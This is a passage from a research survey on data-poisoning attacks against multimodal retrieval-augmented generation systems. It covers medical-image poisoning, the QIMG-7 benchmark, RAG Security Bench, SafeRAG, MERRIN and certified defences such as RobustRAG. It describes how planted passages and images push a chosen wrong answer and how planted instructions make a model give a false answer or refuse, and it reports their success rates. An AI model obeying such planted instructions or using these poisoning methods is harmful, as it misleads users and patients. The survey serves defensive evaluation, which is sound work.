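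### What the teams released

Yang and colleagues link to a public code repository. According to Promptfoo's security catalogue entry *Query-Agnostic Poisoning of Medical Multimodal RAG*, the repository contains the attack and evaluation code with sample datasets. Neither source states a licence or makes clear whether the samples include the finished poisoned entries. Zuo and colleagues give no link to code or data, so anyone repeating MedThreatRAG would have to rebuild its poisoned entries from the paper's description.

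Medical data is harder to share than ordinary photographs. MIMIC-CXR comes from real patients, and PhysioNet, a repository for medical research data, provides it only under a credentialed licence. A poisoned version of its reports would presumably have to stay under similar terms. Lee and colleagues showed one way to do this by releasing their MC-CXR benchmark through PhysioNet without redistributing the original X-rays. MC-CXR pairs true and misleading context for the same patient, which neither attack study supplies, but a tester would have to add a knowledge base and a retriever.

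### From these tests to a hospital

Neither attack study used a working hospital system. Yang and colleagues built each knowledge base from a dataset's training images and took the queries from its test images, so the attacker's sample, the collection and the patients all came from one source. A hospital's archive would mix machines, patient groups and reporting styles. The hospital might also use a retriever trained on medical images, as Shang and colleagues did, instead of a general one such as CLIP. M3Att was not tested on CT or MRI scans, which consist of many slices.

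Getting 40 false entries into the archive could be the hardest part of the attack, and both studies assume the attacker can do it. A hospital can require a login for every upload, tie each report to a patient and a named radiologist, and keep a log that lets staff remove everything from a compromised account. Zuo and colleagues recommend signed records and quick rollback but did not test them. An insider or a hijacked data feed might get past such controls, and a system that gathers cases from the open web would have few of them.

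The tests also measure only the model's output. A radiologist who reads the X-ray before the model's draft may notice that the two disagree, but one who reads the draft first may be swayed by it. This is especially likely with M3Att's errors, which concern matters of degree on which doctors differ. To measure harm to patients, researchers would need clinicians to read the same cases with clean and with poisoned assistance, then compare their final diagnoses.

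## A benchmark with matched clean and false evidence: QIMG-7

The attacks described so far alter images, text or both, but each team chose its own questions and systems, so their results do not show which kind of false evidence does more harm. *Trust Before Fusion* (Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov, 2026) introduces QIMG-7, a benchmark that directly compares false text with corrupted images. It first appeared in July 2026 and gives a system the same question many times, with the text true or false and the image intact or corrupted.

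### Questions, passages and pictures

The questions, such as "What can you tell me about the Palace of Versailles?", call for a few sentences of factual prose. Eletter and colleagues started with 766 questions from four existing sets: LongFact, Biography, AlpacaFact and FAVA. Only five failed the checks for usable evidence. To limit the amount of testing, the team kept the first 50 questions from LongFact and the first 20 from each of the other sets, 110 in all. Taking the first questions avoided favouring those on which some attack had worked, but it did not produce a random sample.

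Each question comes with five true passages and a false version of each. A language model wrote the false versions, with instructions to stay on topic but get at least two facts wrong. For example, the false text about Versailles describes it as a modestly decorated military headquarters in Lyon. The model used four strategies, each in roughly a quarter of the 550 false passages: changing plain facts such as years, contradicting the original, framing true statements misleadingly, and inventing details.

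Each question also has a picture, found by searching for the question, and seven corrupted versions of it. The false caption in the table comes from the benchmark. The other examples are invented to show what each corruption does.

| Picture | What changes | Example for Versailles |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Nothing | The palace with its own caption |
| Caption flip | The caption only | The palace, captioned as a modern office block in Berlin |
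| Entity swap | The whole picture | A photograph that belongs to another question |
| Semantic rewrite | What the picture shows | The palace redrawn as a plain barracks |
| Typography | Words written into the picture | "Army headquarters, Lyon" across the front |
| Adversarial patch | A small area, computed against CLIP | A patch that pulls the embedding towards "fortress" |
| Image blend | A second picture mixed in | A roller coaster showing through the façade |
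| Style transfer | Colour and texture | The palace in the style of another picture |

Eight pictures with true text and the same eight with false text make 16 conditions. Asking 110 questions under each condition gives 1,760 rows, and every method is tested on all of them.

The undefended system, Full-MM, receives five passages, one picture, and the picture's title, caption and web address. A judge model, GPT-4o mini, compares each answer with the true passages and scores it 1 if supported, 0.5 if partly supported, 0.25 if uncertain and 0 if unsupported. The support score is the average of these scores.

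### One question under 16 conditions

Suppose the system describes Versailles correctly when the text is true and the picture is intact. Swapping in false passages while keeping the picture shows the effect of false text. Restoring the true passages and testing the seven corrupted pictures shows the effect of each corruption. The remaining seven conditions pair false text with each corrupted picture to show whether the two reinforce each other.

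In one of those seven, with false text and the false caption, Full-MM answered that Versailles was built as a fortress, stands in Lyon and serves as a French military headquarters. The judge gave the answer 0. In this case we can trace the error to the text, because Lyon and the headquarters come from it and the answer doesn't mention Berlin. A test with only this condition would usually leave the source of an error unclear.

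Let $s_q(t,i)$ be the score for question $q$ with text $t$ and image $i$, where image 0 is the intact picture and images 1 to 7 are the corrupted ones. The two effects are

$$\text{text effect}=\operatorname{avg}_q\left[s_q(\text{true},0)-s_q(\text{false},0)\right]$$

$$\text{image effect}=\operatorname{avg}_q\left[s_q(\text{true},0)-\frac{1}{7}\sum_{a=1}^{7}s_q(\text{true},a)\right]$$

Each subtraction compares scores on the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions cancel out. Without pairing, these differences can badly distort the result. Full-MM scored 0.988 on LongFact with true text and 0.267 on Biography with false text. Comparing these two scores would give a drop of 72 points, but the actual drops were 32 points on LongFact and 57 on Biography.

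These are Full-MM's scores with GPT-4o mini, giving each of the four question sets equal weight:

| | Intact picture | Corrupted picture, average of seven |
|---|---|---|
| True text | 0.904 | 0.908 |
| False text | 0.479 | 0.491 |

False text lowered the support score by 42 points, from 0.908 to 0.490 over all eight picture conditions, while corrupting the picture raised it by a fraction of a point. False text and false pictures did not reinforce each other on average, since corrupted pictures changed the score by no more than about a point with either true or false text. The three defences that take account of images showed the same pattern, with text effects of 9.3 to 15.1 points and image effects of at most 2.6 points in either direction.

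An effect of 2.6 points is hard to distinguish from noise. The benchmark includes answers that GPT-4o mini writes from memory, without evidence, so they should score the same in every condition. But Eletter and colleagues generated a new answer for each row, and on FAVA the average was 0.622 in the rows with true text and 0.588 in those with false text, a difference of 3.4 points. Over all four sets the difference was 0.3 points, but that comparison averages eight conditions on each side, while the image effect depends on a single condition with an intact picture.

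### Why corrupted pictures changed so little

Most of these questions do not need a picture. With true text, GPT-4o mini scored 0.920 from the passages alone and 0.908 when it also received the picture, so corrupting the picture removes little useful information. The scoring probably also understates the picture's value, because the judge is given the true passages and the intact picture's caption but not the picture itself, and may give no credit for a correct detail visible only in the picture.

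Some corrupted pictures also contain no false fact. For example, a picture of Versailles recoloured to match another picture still shows Versailles. Two authors inspected 56 corrupted pictures. One found a false fact in 73% of them and the other in 82%, and each judged 66% believable. With false text, the average score ranged from 0.466 for false captions to 0.536 for blended pictures, so the image blend, if anything, helped.

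The passages may simply have provided stronger evidence. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, measured how strongly four open models favoured one answer over another given only a text, only an image, and neither. They then predicted the preference when the model received both:

$$s=\beta_T e_T+\beta_V e_V+\pi_0$$

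Here $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the strengths of the text and image evidence in log-odds, $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are the weights the model gives them, and $\pi_0$ is its preference without either. The formula explained 69–86% of the variation in the models' preferences, including for combinations of blurred images and garbled text not used to fit it. It also shows how a model can follow the text while giving images more weight. Suppose the text favours one answer by 4 in log-odds and the image favours the other by 1, with weights of 0.8 and 1.2 and no prior preference. The total is $3.2-1.2=2$, which gives the text's answer a probability of 88%.

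Models differ in how much they follow images over text, so QIMG-7's small image effect may not carry over to other models, even on similar questions. *The Illusion of Grounding* (Basavaraj and Chandel, 2026) used pairs of conflicts with the roles reversed. In one, the image shows a cat and the text describes a dog; in the other, the image shows a dog and the text describes a cat. A model that answers "dog" both times favors that answer regardless of its source. InternVL3 followed the image both times in 52.0% of pairs and the text both times in 15.2%, while a small LLaVA model did so in 15.6% and 56.5%. QIMG-7 doesn't reverse the roles, and its true text usually agrees with what the generator learned in training. Its text effect therefore compares text that agrees with that knowledge to text that contradicts it.

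The choice of questions matters at least as much. Catapang (2026), in *When Image and Text Disagree*, tested four open models on charts and exam questions, where the image often holds the answer. Conflict between text and image lowered accuracy by 17–46 points, and models that favoured text were especially vulnerable when only the image was right. QIMG-7 also combines false text with intact pictures, but those pictures seldom contain enough to answer the question. The false pictures used by Liang and colleagues had a much larger effect because the questions asked about a visible detail and the picture was the generator's only retrieved evidence.

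### Choosing between memory, text and image

When given false text, Full-MM scored much lower than the same model without retrieval (0.490 against 0.765). Eletter and colleagues therefore propose source-aware trust resolution, in which the system decides which evidence to use for each question. The method requires no training, only extra calls to a language model.

The best-performing variant, Field-Selector, first writes three answers: one from memory, one from the text, and one from the text and picture together. A language model then reads the question, the passages, the picture's caption and all three answers, rates the text as trustworthy, conflicting, weak or suspicious, and chooses an answer. The system uses that choice only if the text is rated trustworthy. Otherwise, a fixed rule returns the answer from memory. The language model never receives the picture itself, so it can detect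 altered pixels only through their effect on the answer that used the picture.

TextTrust is simpler and never uses an image. A model takes the question and the passages and classifies the text as reliable or unreliable. The system then answers either from the text or from memory.

| Method | True text | False text | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.920 | 0.430 | 0.675 |
| Answer-Consensus | 0.908 | 0.481 | 0.695 |
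| Full-MM | 0.908 | 0.490 | 0.699 |
| Memory only | 0.768 | 0.765 | 0.766 |
| TextTrust | 0.836 | 0.765 | 0.800 |
| Field-Selector | 0.881 | 0.751 | 0.816 |

The balanced score is the average of the first two columns. Answer-Consensus picks whichever of the three answers most resembles the other two. It failed because two of the three come from the same passages, so when the text is false, those two answers tend to contain the same error.

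Field-Selector's lead of 1.5 points over TextTrust has a 95% confidence interval from −0.6 to 3.6 points, so the benchmark does not establish which is better overall. Field-Selector scored clearly higher with true text. TextTrust costs an estimated $0.23 per thousand questions, compared with $1.14 for Field-Selector. It is also cheaper than Full-MM, which costs $0.56, because sending a picture uses many tokens.

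Field-Selector made little use of images. With true text, it returned the text-only answer in 74.9% of rows, the memory answer in 19.1% and the answer from text and picture in 6.0%. With false text, it returned the memory answer 98.9% of the time. In a rerun of the LongFact questions, removing the text rating lowered the score with false text from 0.958 to 0.720, while removing any other field, including the image rating, lowered it by at most 1.2 points. A perfect detector of false text that ignored images and switched between the text-only and memory answers would score $(0.920+0.765)/2\approx0.842$. Field-Selector is within three points of that, so a defence has little to gain on this benchmark from handling images well.

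TextTrust's scores with false text are identical to the memory-only scores on all four question sets, which suggests that it rejected nearly all the false text. It also seems to have rejected much of the true text. If these rejections were unrelated to how hard the questions were, the share would be about

$$\frac{0.920-0.836}{0.920-0.768}\approx55\%$$

The balanced score understates this loss for most operators, because it assumes that half of all questions come with false text, and their share would be far smaller. If the text is false for a share $\pi$ of questions, and a method scores $C$ with true text and $F$ with false text, its expected score is $(1-\pi)C+\pi F$. On these figures, Field-Selector outscores Full-MM only when $\pi$ exceeds about 9%, and TextTrust does so only when it exceeds about 21%. The thresholds are rough, since Field-Selector's loss with true text is uncertain.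 An operator might still accept the loss if a confident falsehood does more damage than an unhelpful answer, as it would in medicine.

### Three other models, and the failure on Llama

Eletter and colleagues repeated the test with three other models, each of which both wrote the answers and rated the evidence. GPT-4o mini graded all the results.

| Model | Full-MM, true text | Full-MM, false text | Field-Selector, true text | Field-Selector, false text |
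|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.908 | 0.490 | 0.881 | 0.751 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.880 | 0.504 | 0.861 | 0.709 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.845 | 0.287 | 0.611 | 0.607 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.633 | 0.376 | 0.748 | 0.255 |

False text sharply lowered the scores of all four models, but the defence worked well only with the two OpenAI models. Under Field-Selector, Qwen scored nearly the same with true and false text, which suggests that it ignored almost all the text and answered from memory. The defence lowered Qwen's score with true text by 23 points. By the same calculation as before, it would raise Qwen's overall score only if more than about 42% of questions came with false text.

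Llama failed in the opposite direction. Field-Selector improved its answers when the text was true but made them 12 points worse when the text was false, presumably because the model rated false passages as trustworthy. The balanced score barely reflects this, falling only from 0.505 without the defence to 0.501 with it. A developer who used Field-Selector with a weak rating model could therefore make a system more vulnerable to attack while seeing only an improvement in tests on clean data.

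All four models date from 2024 or 2025. Newer models may recall more facts and assess evidence more accurately, so the damage from false evidence and the benefit of the defence could both differ today.

### What the benchmark leaves out

QIMG-7 gives the false evidence directly to the generator, so it tests the generation condition but not the retrieval condition. A corruption that would never be retrieved counts as much as one that would always rank first, and the benchmark cannot measure the benefit of a defence that improves ranking.

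In every false-text condition, all five passages are false, although an attacker often controls only some of the results. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a companion study on text alone, included a condition in which half the passages were false. GPT-4o mini's factuality score was 75.9 without retrieval, 85.3 with true passages, 53.9 with the mixture and 39.9 with only false passages. That study's defence compares claims across passages and decides whether to use them at all. It accepted the evidence for 87.2% of questions with true passages, 48.6% with the mixture and none with only false passages. Partly false evidence is therefore probably harder to classify than anything in QIMG-7.

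The false passages in QIMG-7 may also be too easy to spot. The language model rewrote each passage separately, so the five versions may contradict one another in ways a reader can notice. An attacker who plants five texts would make them agree, as in PoisonedRAG. *MIRAGE* concedes that its own defence may treat misinformation as trustworthy when several sources repeat it. None of the false text in QIMG-7 was written to target Field-Selector, so the results provide little evidence about adaptive attacks.

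Falling back on memory works here because the model can already answer many of the questions. On LongFact, which supplies 50 of the 110 questions, GPT-4o mini scored about 0.96 from memory alone. A museum assistant could not give the colour of the boathouse roof from memory, nor could a company's assistant give the notice period in a contract. If such systems rejected the evidence, they would have no answer to give.

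The questions are all in English, and the corruption is synthetic. Real errors range from slight mistakes in good sources to obvious spam. Eletter and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks include questions that require an image to answer, such as those about charts, scanned documents or the identity of an object.

The marking favours retrieval. The judge compares each answer with the true passages, which the text-only system receives in half of the conditions. A correct answer from memory may lose marks for mentioning facts that those passages omit. Part of the gap between 0.768 and 0.920 may therefore come from the marking rather than from better answers.

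The judge also makes mistakes. One task was to write a biography of William Post, and the corrupted picture's caption named him as the inventor of the microwave oven. Full-MM repeated the claim. Field-Selector rejected it and answered from memory about a lottery winner, with a wrong date of birth and other errors, but the judge gave that answer full marks. Six other judge models re-marked 512 answers and also scored Field-Selector higher than Full-MM, but its lead varied from 3.9 to 20.3 points depending on the judge.

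Human checks support the direction of the results. One annotator marked 96 answers and agreed with the judge on 78. By these marks, Full-MM's score fell from 0.922 with true text to 0.406 with false text, and Field-Selector's fell from 0.922 to 0.750. However, members of the team did the checks themselves, and the marks cover only 16 answers for each combination of method and text type.

The team released the questions, passages, generated answers and evaluation code, but not the images whose licences forbid redistribution. For those, it supplies source details and scripts to rebuild them. Someone who repeats the test later may find that a source page is gone or that the image editor produces a different picture from the same instruction.

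## Other test collections and what each leaves out

QIMG-7 does not include the search step. Other collections supply some of what it lacks. Some contain questions that vision-language models find hard, some contain attacks on text-based RAG, and some require searching unaltered images and text. None of those described here combines a searchable image collection with a varied set of attacks.

### Hard questions about ordinary photographs

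In research on vision-language models, an "adversarial" question can simply be one that models tend to get wrong. For Adversarial VQA, published in 2021, people looked at photographs and wrote questions that a model answered wrongly. NaturalBench, from 2024, pairs ordinary photographs so that the same question has a different answer for each. A model that ignores the picture and guesses from the question must get one of the two wrong. Neither set includes a knowledge base or computed perturbations.

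These sets are a useful baseline because a generator that miscounts the birds in an unaltered photograph will give wrong answers even without an attacker. But a high score is little evidence of robustness to attacks, since a model could answer every NaturalBench question correctly and still fail once projected gradient descent has changed each colour value by a few levels.

To turn such a set into a retrieval test, a tester would also have to add a collection to search and rewrite each question to name its subject. A question like "Are there more than two birds?" makes sense only with its picture and gives a retriever almost nothing to search for.

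In their survey of multimodal RAG, Abootorabi and colleagues name dozens of datasets and benchmarks but describe only one, Counterfactual VQA (2021), as a test against adversarial inputs. That description is loose, since the work deals with models that guess answers from the wording of the question.

### RSB: thirteen attacks on text-based systems

The broadest security test, RAG Security Bench (RSB), is for text. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) introduced it and compares 13 attacks and seven defences under the same conditions. Seven of the attacks are meant to make the system give a chosen wrong answer, three to make it refuse chosen questions, and three to make it refuse any question that contains a trigger phrase. By default, the retriever returns five texts and GPT-4o mini writes the answer.

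The questions come from five standard sets, including Natural Questions and HotpotQA. For each category of attack, the team sampled 500 questions from a set, discarded those for which the system already gave the attacker's answer, and kept 100. This filter excludes errors that the system would have made without an attack. The MM-MEPA experiments seem to have counted such errors as successful attacks.

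RSB generates new poisoned texts using each attack's own method, and its results show how much published success rates depend on the set-up. In RSB, PoisonedRAG's black-box attack succeeded on 62% of Natural Questions items, compared with 97% in the original study, although Zhang and colleagues used the original code. The retriever still returned the poisoned texts. Much of the difference came from the language model used to write them. When GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o mini, the success rate rose to 84%.

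The similarity measure can matter even more. Phantom, one of the trigger attacks, never succeeded on Natural Questions when the retriever used cosine similarity, but succeeded 97% of the time with the dot product. A benchmark that used only cosine similarity would have made Phantom look harmless. As in the boathouse example, the dot product favors longer vectors, so an attacker can raise a passage's score by increasing its vector's length as well as by changing its direction.

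### The ten expanded collections

Each of RSB's five question sets also comes in two expanded versions, which add five or 30 texts supporting the correct answer to every target question. Most attacks became much weaker. These are the success rates on Natural Questions:

| Attack | Original collection | 5 correct texts added | 30 correct texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% | 3% |
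| Planted instruction to give the false answer | 94% | 16% | 8% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| Planted instruction to refuse | 85% | 3% | 2% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding relevant material to a knowledge base is a simple and effective layer of defence. That conclusion is weakened because GPT-4o mini wrote the added texts and each one begins with the exact target question. PoisonedRAG uses the same technique to get its own texts retrieved.

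A rough calculation suggests that this trick explains most of the change in retrieval. PoisonedRAG plants five texts per question. If all texts that begin with the question were equally likely to be retrieved, the planted texts would fill 5/10 (50%) of the retrieved places in the smaller expansion and 5/35 (14%) in the larger one. The measured shares were 48% and 19%.

The expansions therefore describe an operator who knows the question and its answer in advance and has prepared up to 30 texts about it. Few operators are in that position. A more realistic version for images would add several genuine photographs of the same object, taken from different angles and captioned by different people.

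CorruptRAG-AK held up best because its designers wanted each planted text to be persuasive on its own. Each text mentions both the correct answer and the false one, so it can address the genuine evidence beside it. Image tests that place true and false entries together should include an attack designed to work alongside true entries. Otherwise, the true entries may seem to provide protection that they would not provide against an attacker who expected them.

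RSB reports accuracy as well as attack success, which helps in judging defences. TrustRAG is a defence that clusters the retrieved texts, removes suspicious ones and lets the model use its own knowledge. It cut PoisonedRAG's success on Natural Questions from 62% to 5%, but its accuracy was stable at a fairly low level. Under the three attacks that make the system refuse chosen questions, accuracy with TrustRAG was 74–76%, while the undefended system scored 99% on the same questions when not under attack. According to Zhang and colleagues, TrustRAG's filter often removed all five retrieved texts even when all of them were harmless. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that replots RSB's results, calls TrustRAG a superior solution and points to its stable accuracy.

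### How far RSB tests images

RSB also includes a multimodal test, which is much smaller than the rest. It uses 50 questions and the InfoSeek knowledge base from *Poisoned-MRAG*, and tests six generators, the newest from early 2025. One of its seven attacks is the dirty-label attack from *Poisoned-MRAG*, and the other six are text attacks adapted to image-text pairs.

| What the planted text does | Attacker's answer given | Correct answer given |
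|---|---|---|
| Describes the image falsely (*Poisoned-MRAG*) | 68–96% | 0–5% |
| Asserts the false answer (PoisonedRAG) | 66–85% | 7–12% |
| Instructs the model to give the false answer | 45–99% | 0–5% |
| Contrasts true and false answers (CorruptRAG-AS) | 70–98% | 0–20% |
| Does the same in the style of a reference text (CorruptRAG-AK) | 83–98% | 1–5% |
| Instructs the model to refuse | 95–100% | 0–5% |
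| Misleads the model into refusing | 68–96% | 4–32% |

GPT-4.1 answered only 1% of the questions correctly under this attack, so a user would have been no better informed than with the other five models. It gave the attacker's answer 45% of the time (third row), compared with at least 88% for the others, but more than half of its answers were wrong in some other way.

All seven attacks pair the user's own photograph with false text. Zhang and colleagues point out that this reduces the task to a text attack, because the copied photograph is enough to ensure retrieval. The test therefore compares seven ways of writing the false text. It includes no false pictures, computed perturbations or attackers who lack the user's photograph. The team used neither the seven defences nor the expanded collections in this part. It also did not publish the generators' accuracy on these 50 questions with a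 clean knowledge base, so readers cannot tell how much the attacks lowered it.

The results support the study's conclusion that vision-language models are vulnerable to malicious retrieved text, but they cannot show how a system would handle the edited pub photograph in Vis-Poison or the unrelated cyclist in *FAIRP*.

### SafeRAG: four attacks in Chinese news text

SafeRAG (2025) is a smaller set with a wider idea of what an attacker might want. As Mu and colleagues describe it, its makers took real news text from five fields, including politics and finance, and built 100 pairs of questions and contexts by hand. The set is in Chinese only. It covers four kinds of harmful text:

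- **Silver noise:** passages that contain only part of the right answer and crowd out fuller ones.
- **Conflict between contexts:** passages that contradict one another.
- **Soft advertising:** promotion worked into otherwise useful text.
- **White denial of service:** text that poses as a safety warning so that the model declines to answer.

One score measures how well the system retrieves the genuine context and keeps out the harmful text. Two others apply to the answer and measure how well the model identifies correct statements and incorrect ones, respectively.

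Zhang and colleagues correctly object that SafeRAG does not thoroughly evaluate existing poisoning methods. It also has just 100 pairs, so each one accounts for a full percentage point of the score. Still, some of its categories would apply to images and should be tested there. For example, a photograph of a kitchen with one conspicuous brand of kettle would be a soft advertisement, and a checker looking for false statements would miss it because it contains none.

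### Searching images with no attacker

The benchmarks closest to ordinary use of multimodal RAG measure whether a system can find and use good evidence. MRAG-Bench (2024) asks multiple-choice questions for which retrieved images should help more than retrieved text. Citing MRAG-Bench, Abootorabi and colleagues describe a weakness in which an item's position among the retrieved results can affect how much a model uses it. An attack test that always lists the poisoned entry first could therefore give a different result from one that shuffles the order.

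*MERRIN* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that search the live web. Answering its 162 questions requires images, video, audio or tables as well as text, and the agent isn't told which. The conflicting and misleading sources come from real search results, and 73.5% of the questions require the agent both to combine several pieces of evidence and to resolve a conflict between them.

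The best agent, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 40.1% of the questions correctly. It reached only 47.7% even with the right sources, so search failures don't explain most of its errors. Scores this low make the set a poor basis for attack experiments, because an attacker can reduce accuracy only on the questions the agent already gets right, about 65 of 162.

The agent's choice of sources also affects which attacks could reach it. Text made up 87.7% of the evidence it retrieved and images only 6.8%, although the annotated evidence contained slightly more images than text. A false picture planted on the web would therefore seldom reach this agent, while false text would be much more likely to. A system that searches only images would be exposed to false pictures instead, so results from a general web agent and from a photo archive would not necessarily agree.

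Wang and colleagues compare MERRIN with nine other benchmarks. Of the nine, they say only SealQA, RamDocs and MMSearch-Plus reflect the noise of real web search. SealQA and RamDocs use only text, while MMSearch-Plus also includes images.

Natural noise is also easier for a system to handle than an attack. A search engine may rank a summary video that omits the crucial equation anywhere in its results, whereas an attacker can keep changing an entry until it ranks first. Because an attacker can also choose to do nothing, accuracy under the worst attack can be no higher than accuracy under natural noise. A system that does badly on MERRIN can therefore hardly be called robust, but a good score would not show that a system can withstand attacks.

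The web also keeps changing, so two teams that run the same questions a month apart may get different sources. And researchers cannot responsibly publish false pages to see whether an agent finds them. An attack version of MERRIN would need a frozen copy of the relevant pages and media that testers could add poisoned entries to.

The 2026 studies of text-image conflict described in the previous section avoid this problem by giving both pieces of evidence directly to the model. They are easy to repeat but leave out the search step.

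### The collections side by side

The table covers the collections that include false or conflicting evidence, with Vis-Poison and QIMG-7 for comparison.

| Collection | What is false or altered | Search tested | Attacks | Size | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSB, text | Stored text | Yes | Regenerated, 13 methods | 100 questions per attack category in each set | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 |
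| RSB, images | Text beside a copy of the user's photograph | Only as part of the whole system | Regenerated, 7 methods | 50 questions | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| SafeRAG | Stored text | Yes | Fixed | 100 pairs | From 2025 or earlier |
| MERRIN | Nothing on purpose | Yes, on the live web | None | 162 questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 mini |
| Vis-Poison | Stored image | Yes | Fixed | 4,416 pictures | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
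| QIMG-7 | Text, image or caption | No | Fixed | 110 questions in 16 conditions | GPT-4.1 mini |

None of the collections in the table includes altered user photographs, which HV-Attack uses. MERRIN is the only one with video and audio, but it does not include attacks. Vis-Poison and QIMG-7 both contain false images. Vis-Poison is released with its data, while QIMG-7 leaves out the images whose licences forbid redistribution.

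Results also depend on the ordinary photographs mixed in with the false pictures. Liang and colleagues used 30,000 of these photographs. In the caption-based system, the retriever returned the false picture for 57.2–79.8% of questions when the photographs came from COCO, and for 67.0–88.0% when they came from Flickr30k. To make results comparable, a benchmark has to fix the ordinary photographs as well as the false pictures.

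Attack researchers still build their own tests. *FAIRP*, which appeared in November 2026, lists three question sets as related benchmarks (MultimodalQA, WebQA and InfoSeek), and none of them contains poisoned entries. This suggests that no suitable benchmark has become standard, though one may exist.

### What the surveys say about the gap

The clearest statement of the shortage comes from a 2025 survey by Abootorabi and colleagues, who write that a "lack of datasets with complex reasoning tasks and multimodal adversarial examples" limits robust evaluation. This single sentence ends a paragraph about efficiency and personalisation, and no count or search supports it. It could refer to two separate shortages or to a shortage of datasets that have both features. The survey also predates Vis-Poison and QIMG-7.

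The two security surveys from 2026 make different claims. Tran and colleagues say that research on attacks against multimodal RAG remains limited, and single out privacy attacks as a promising direction. They do not say that datasets are scarce, but their table of five robustness benchmarks suggests it, because every dataset in it is text. The table includes RSB but omits its InfoSeek test. They discuss poisoning in multimodal RAG only briefly, citing just *MM-PoisonRAG* and *Spa-VLM*, so they may call the research limited partly because they covered little of it.

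Mu and colleagues argue that RAG security lacks standard end-to-end benchmarks, and that fixed datasets become less effective as attackers find new methods. Of the six datasets they compare, only SafeRAG contains attacks designed for RAG. Their criticisms are about RAG in general, but they also apply to multimodal systems.

One survey asserts a shortage of multimodal adversarial data, and the other two are consistent with that claim. The attack studies are better evidence of the shortage, because nearly all of them had to make their own false entries.

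### Why there are so few

The surveys do not explain the shortage, apart from the remark about fixed datasets. The likely reasons have to be inferred from how individual teams built their tests, and nobody has measured which reason matters most.

*FAIRP* and the "One Pic" study found that perturbed images seldom work on a retriever other than the one they were computed for, so a published set of them would be a test of one retriever. A team could publish the attack code instead, but every user would then have to spend compute running it.

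For RSB, Zhang and colleagues estimated that running the black-box PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions cost about $10 with GPT-4o mini as the writer, $96 with GPT-4.1 and $390 with GPT-4. For all 15 collections, the totals would be $150, $1,440 and $5,850. They chose the cheapest model, which produced the 62% success rate instead of 84%. Cost therefore led them to test a weaker attack than a determined attacker could afford. Model prices have changed since then, but building a multimodal version would also mean paying for image generation or hours of gradient descent.

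Checking the material takes skilled labour. For MERRIN, a second annotator reviewed every question, and reviewers rejected 39.5% of the candidates in the first round. Revision made 45.3% of those acceptable. At these rates, the team needed about 207 candidates to produce 162 questions, none of which involved a forged entry. For an attack set, somebody must also confirm that the genuine entry supports the correct answer, that the false one clearly supports the attacker's, and that nothing else in the picture reveals the forgery. At two minutes a picture, one person would need about 147 hours to check the 4,416 pictures in Vis-Poison. Liang and colleagues used a model instead, but its results did not always match human judgements of whether an edit had worked.

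Licences are a further obstacle. An attack set consists of altered images, and some licences let people share a photograph but not a changed version of it. The terms for patient data, such as the chest X-rays in MIMIC-CXR, are stricter still. QIMG-7's team released links and editing scripts instead of the altered images, but this only partly solves the problem.

A convincing forgery can do harm outside the test. The false caption about P. Susheela's earrings is trivial, but the same method could attach a crime to a photograph of a living person. Once such a file is public, a web crawler could copy it into a real knowledge base without the label that marks it as false. Invented people and places would avoid this, but testers could not use them to measure how often a false picture overrides a correct closed-book answer, because a generator has no training data about them. Real buildings, animals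 and everyday objects are probably the best compromise, since a false claim about the colour of a pub's downspouts is unlikely to hurt anyone.

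## Defences that examine retrieved items separately: IRAG and RobustRAG

Because stored attacks cannot show how a system would handle new ones, some researchers design systems so that they can calculate the worst case.

When a generator reads all the retrieved entries in one prompt, a poisoned entry can affect how the generator uses the others, for instance by containing an instruction to ignore them. If the system instead asks the question once per entry, showing the generator only that entry each time, a poisoned entry can spoil only one answer. The system can then combine the answers using a rule that limits each answer's influence.

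*Robust multimodal retrieval-augmented generation via hazard separation* (IRAG), a paper at the ACM Web Conference 2026, applies separation to multimodal systems. The certified guarantees come from RobustRAG, an earlier defence for text that Xiang, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024). For some questions, they can prove that no attacker limited to a given number of passages can make RobustRAG's answer wrong. Their proofs and measurements apply to RobustRAG and are not evidence of how well IRAG performs.

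### A simplified vote

Suppose the museum assistant retrieves ten entries about the boathouse and asks about each one separately. Seven answers are "green", two are "red" and one is "I don't know". An attacker who controls $c$ of the ten entries can at most move $c$ votes from the leading answer to the runner-up, and each move narrows the margin by two. With $v_1$ votes for the leader and $v_2$ for the runner-up, the leader is safe if

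$$v_1-v_2>2c$$

The margin is 5. Two poisoned entries could bring the vote to 5–4, and "green" would still win, but three could make it 4–5, and "green" would lose. The rule also works when the observed vote may already include poisoned entries. If an operator sees 7–2 and trusts that at most two entries are poisoned, they can conclude that "green" would have led without them.

RobustRAG uses a vote only for multiple-choice questions, and its rule differs slightly from the simpler one. It assumes that $c$ planted passages displace the $c$ lowest-ranked genuine ones, and it requires the leading answer's margin among the remaining genuine passages to exceed $c$. If the two displaced votes were both for "green", the remaining votes are 5–2, and the margin of 3 is enough. The two rules agree whenever all the displaced votes were for the leading answer. But if the three lowest-ranked passages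 included both votes for "red", the remaining votes would be 6–0, and RobustRAG could certify the answer against three planted passages where the simpler rule could not.

### From votes to written answers

A vote works badly on free text because it treats "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers. One of RobustRAG's two solutions is to count keywords:

1. The model answers from each passage separately, or says "I don't know" if the passage is irrelevant.
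2. The system extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer, however often it appears there.
3. It keeps the keywords whose count reaches $\min(0.2n,\,3)$, where $n$ is the number of answers other than "I don't know". These are the default settings for short answers.
4. The model answers the question again from an alphabetical list of the surviving keywords, without seeing the passages.

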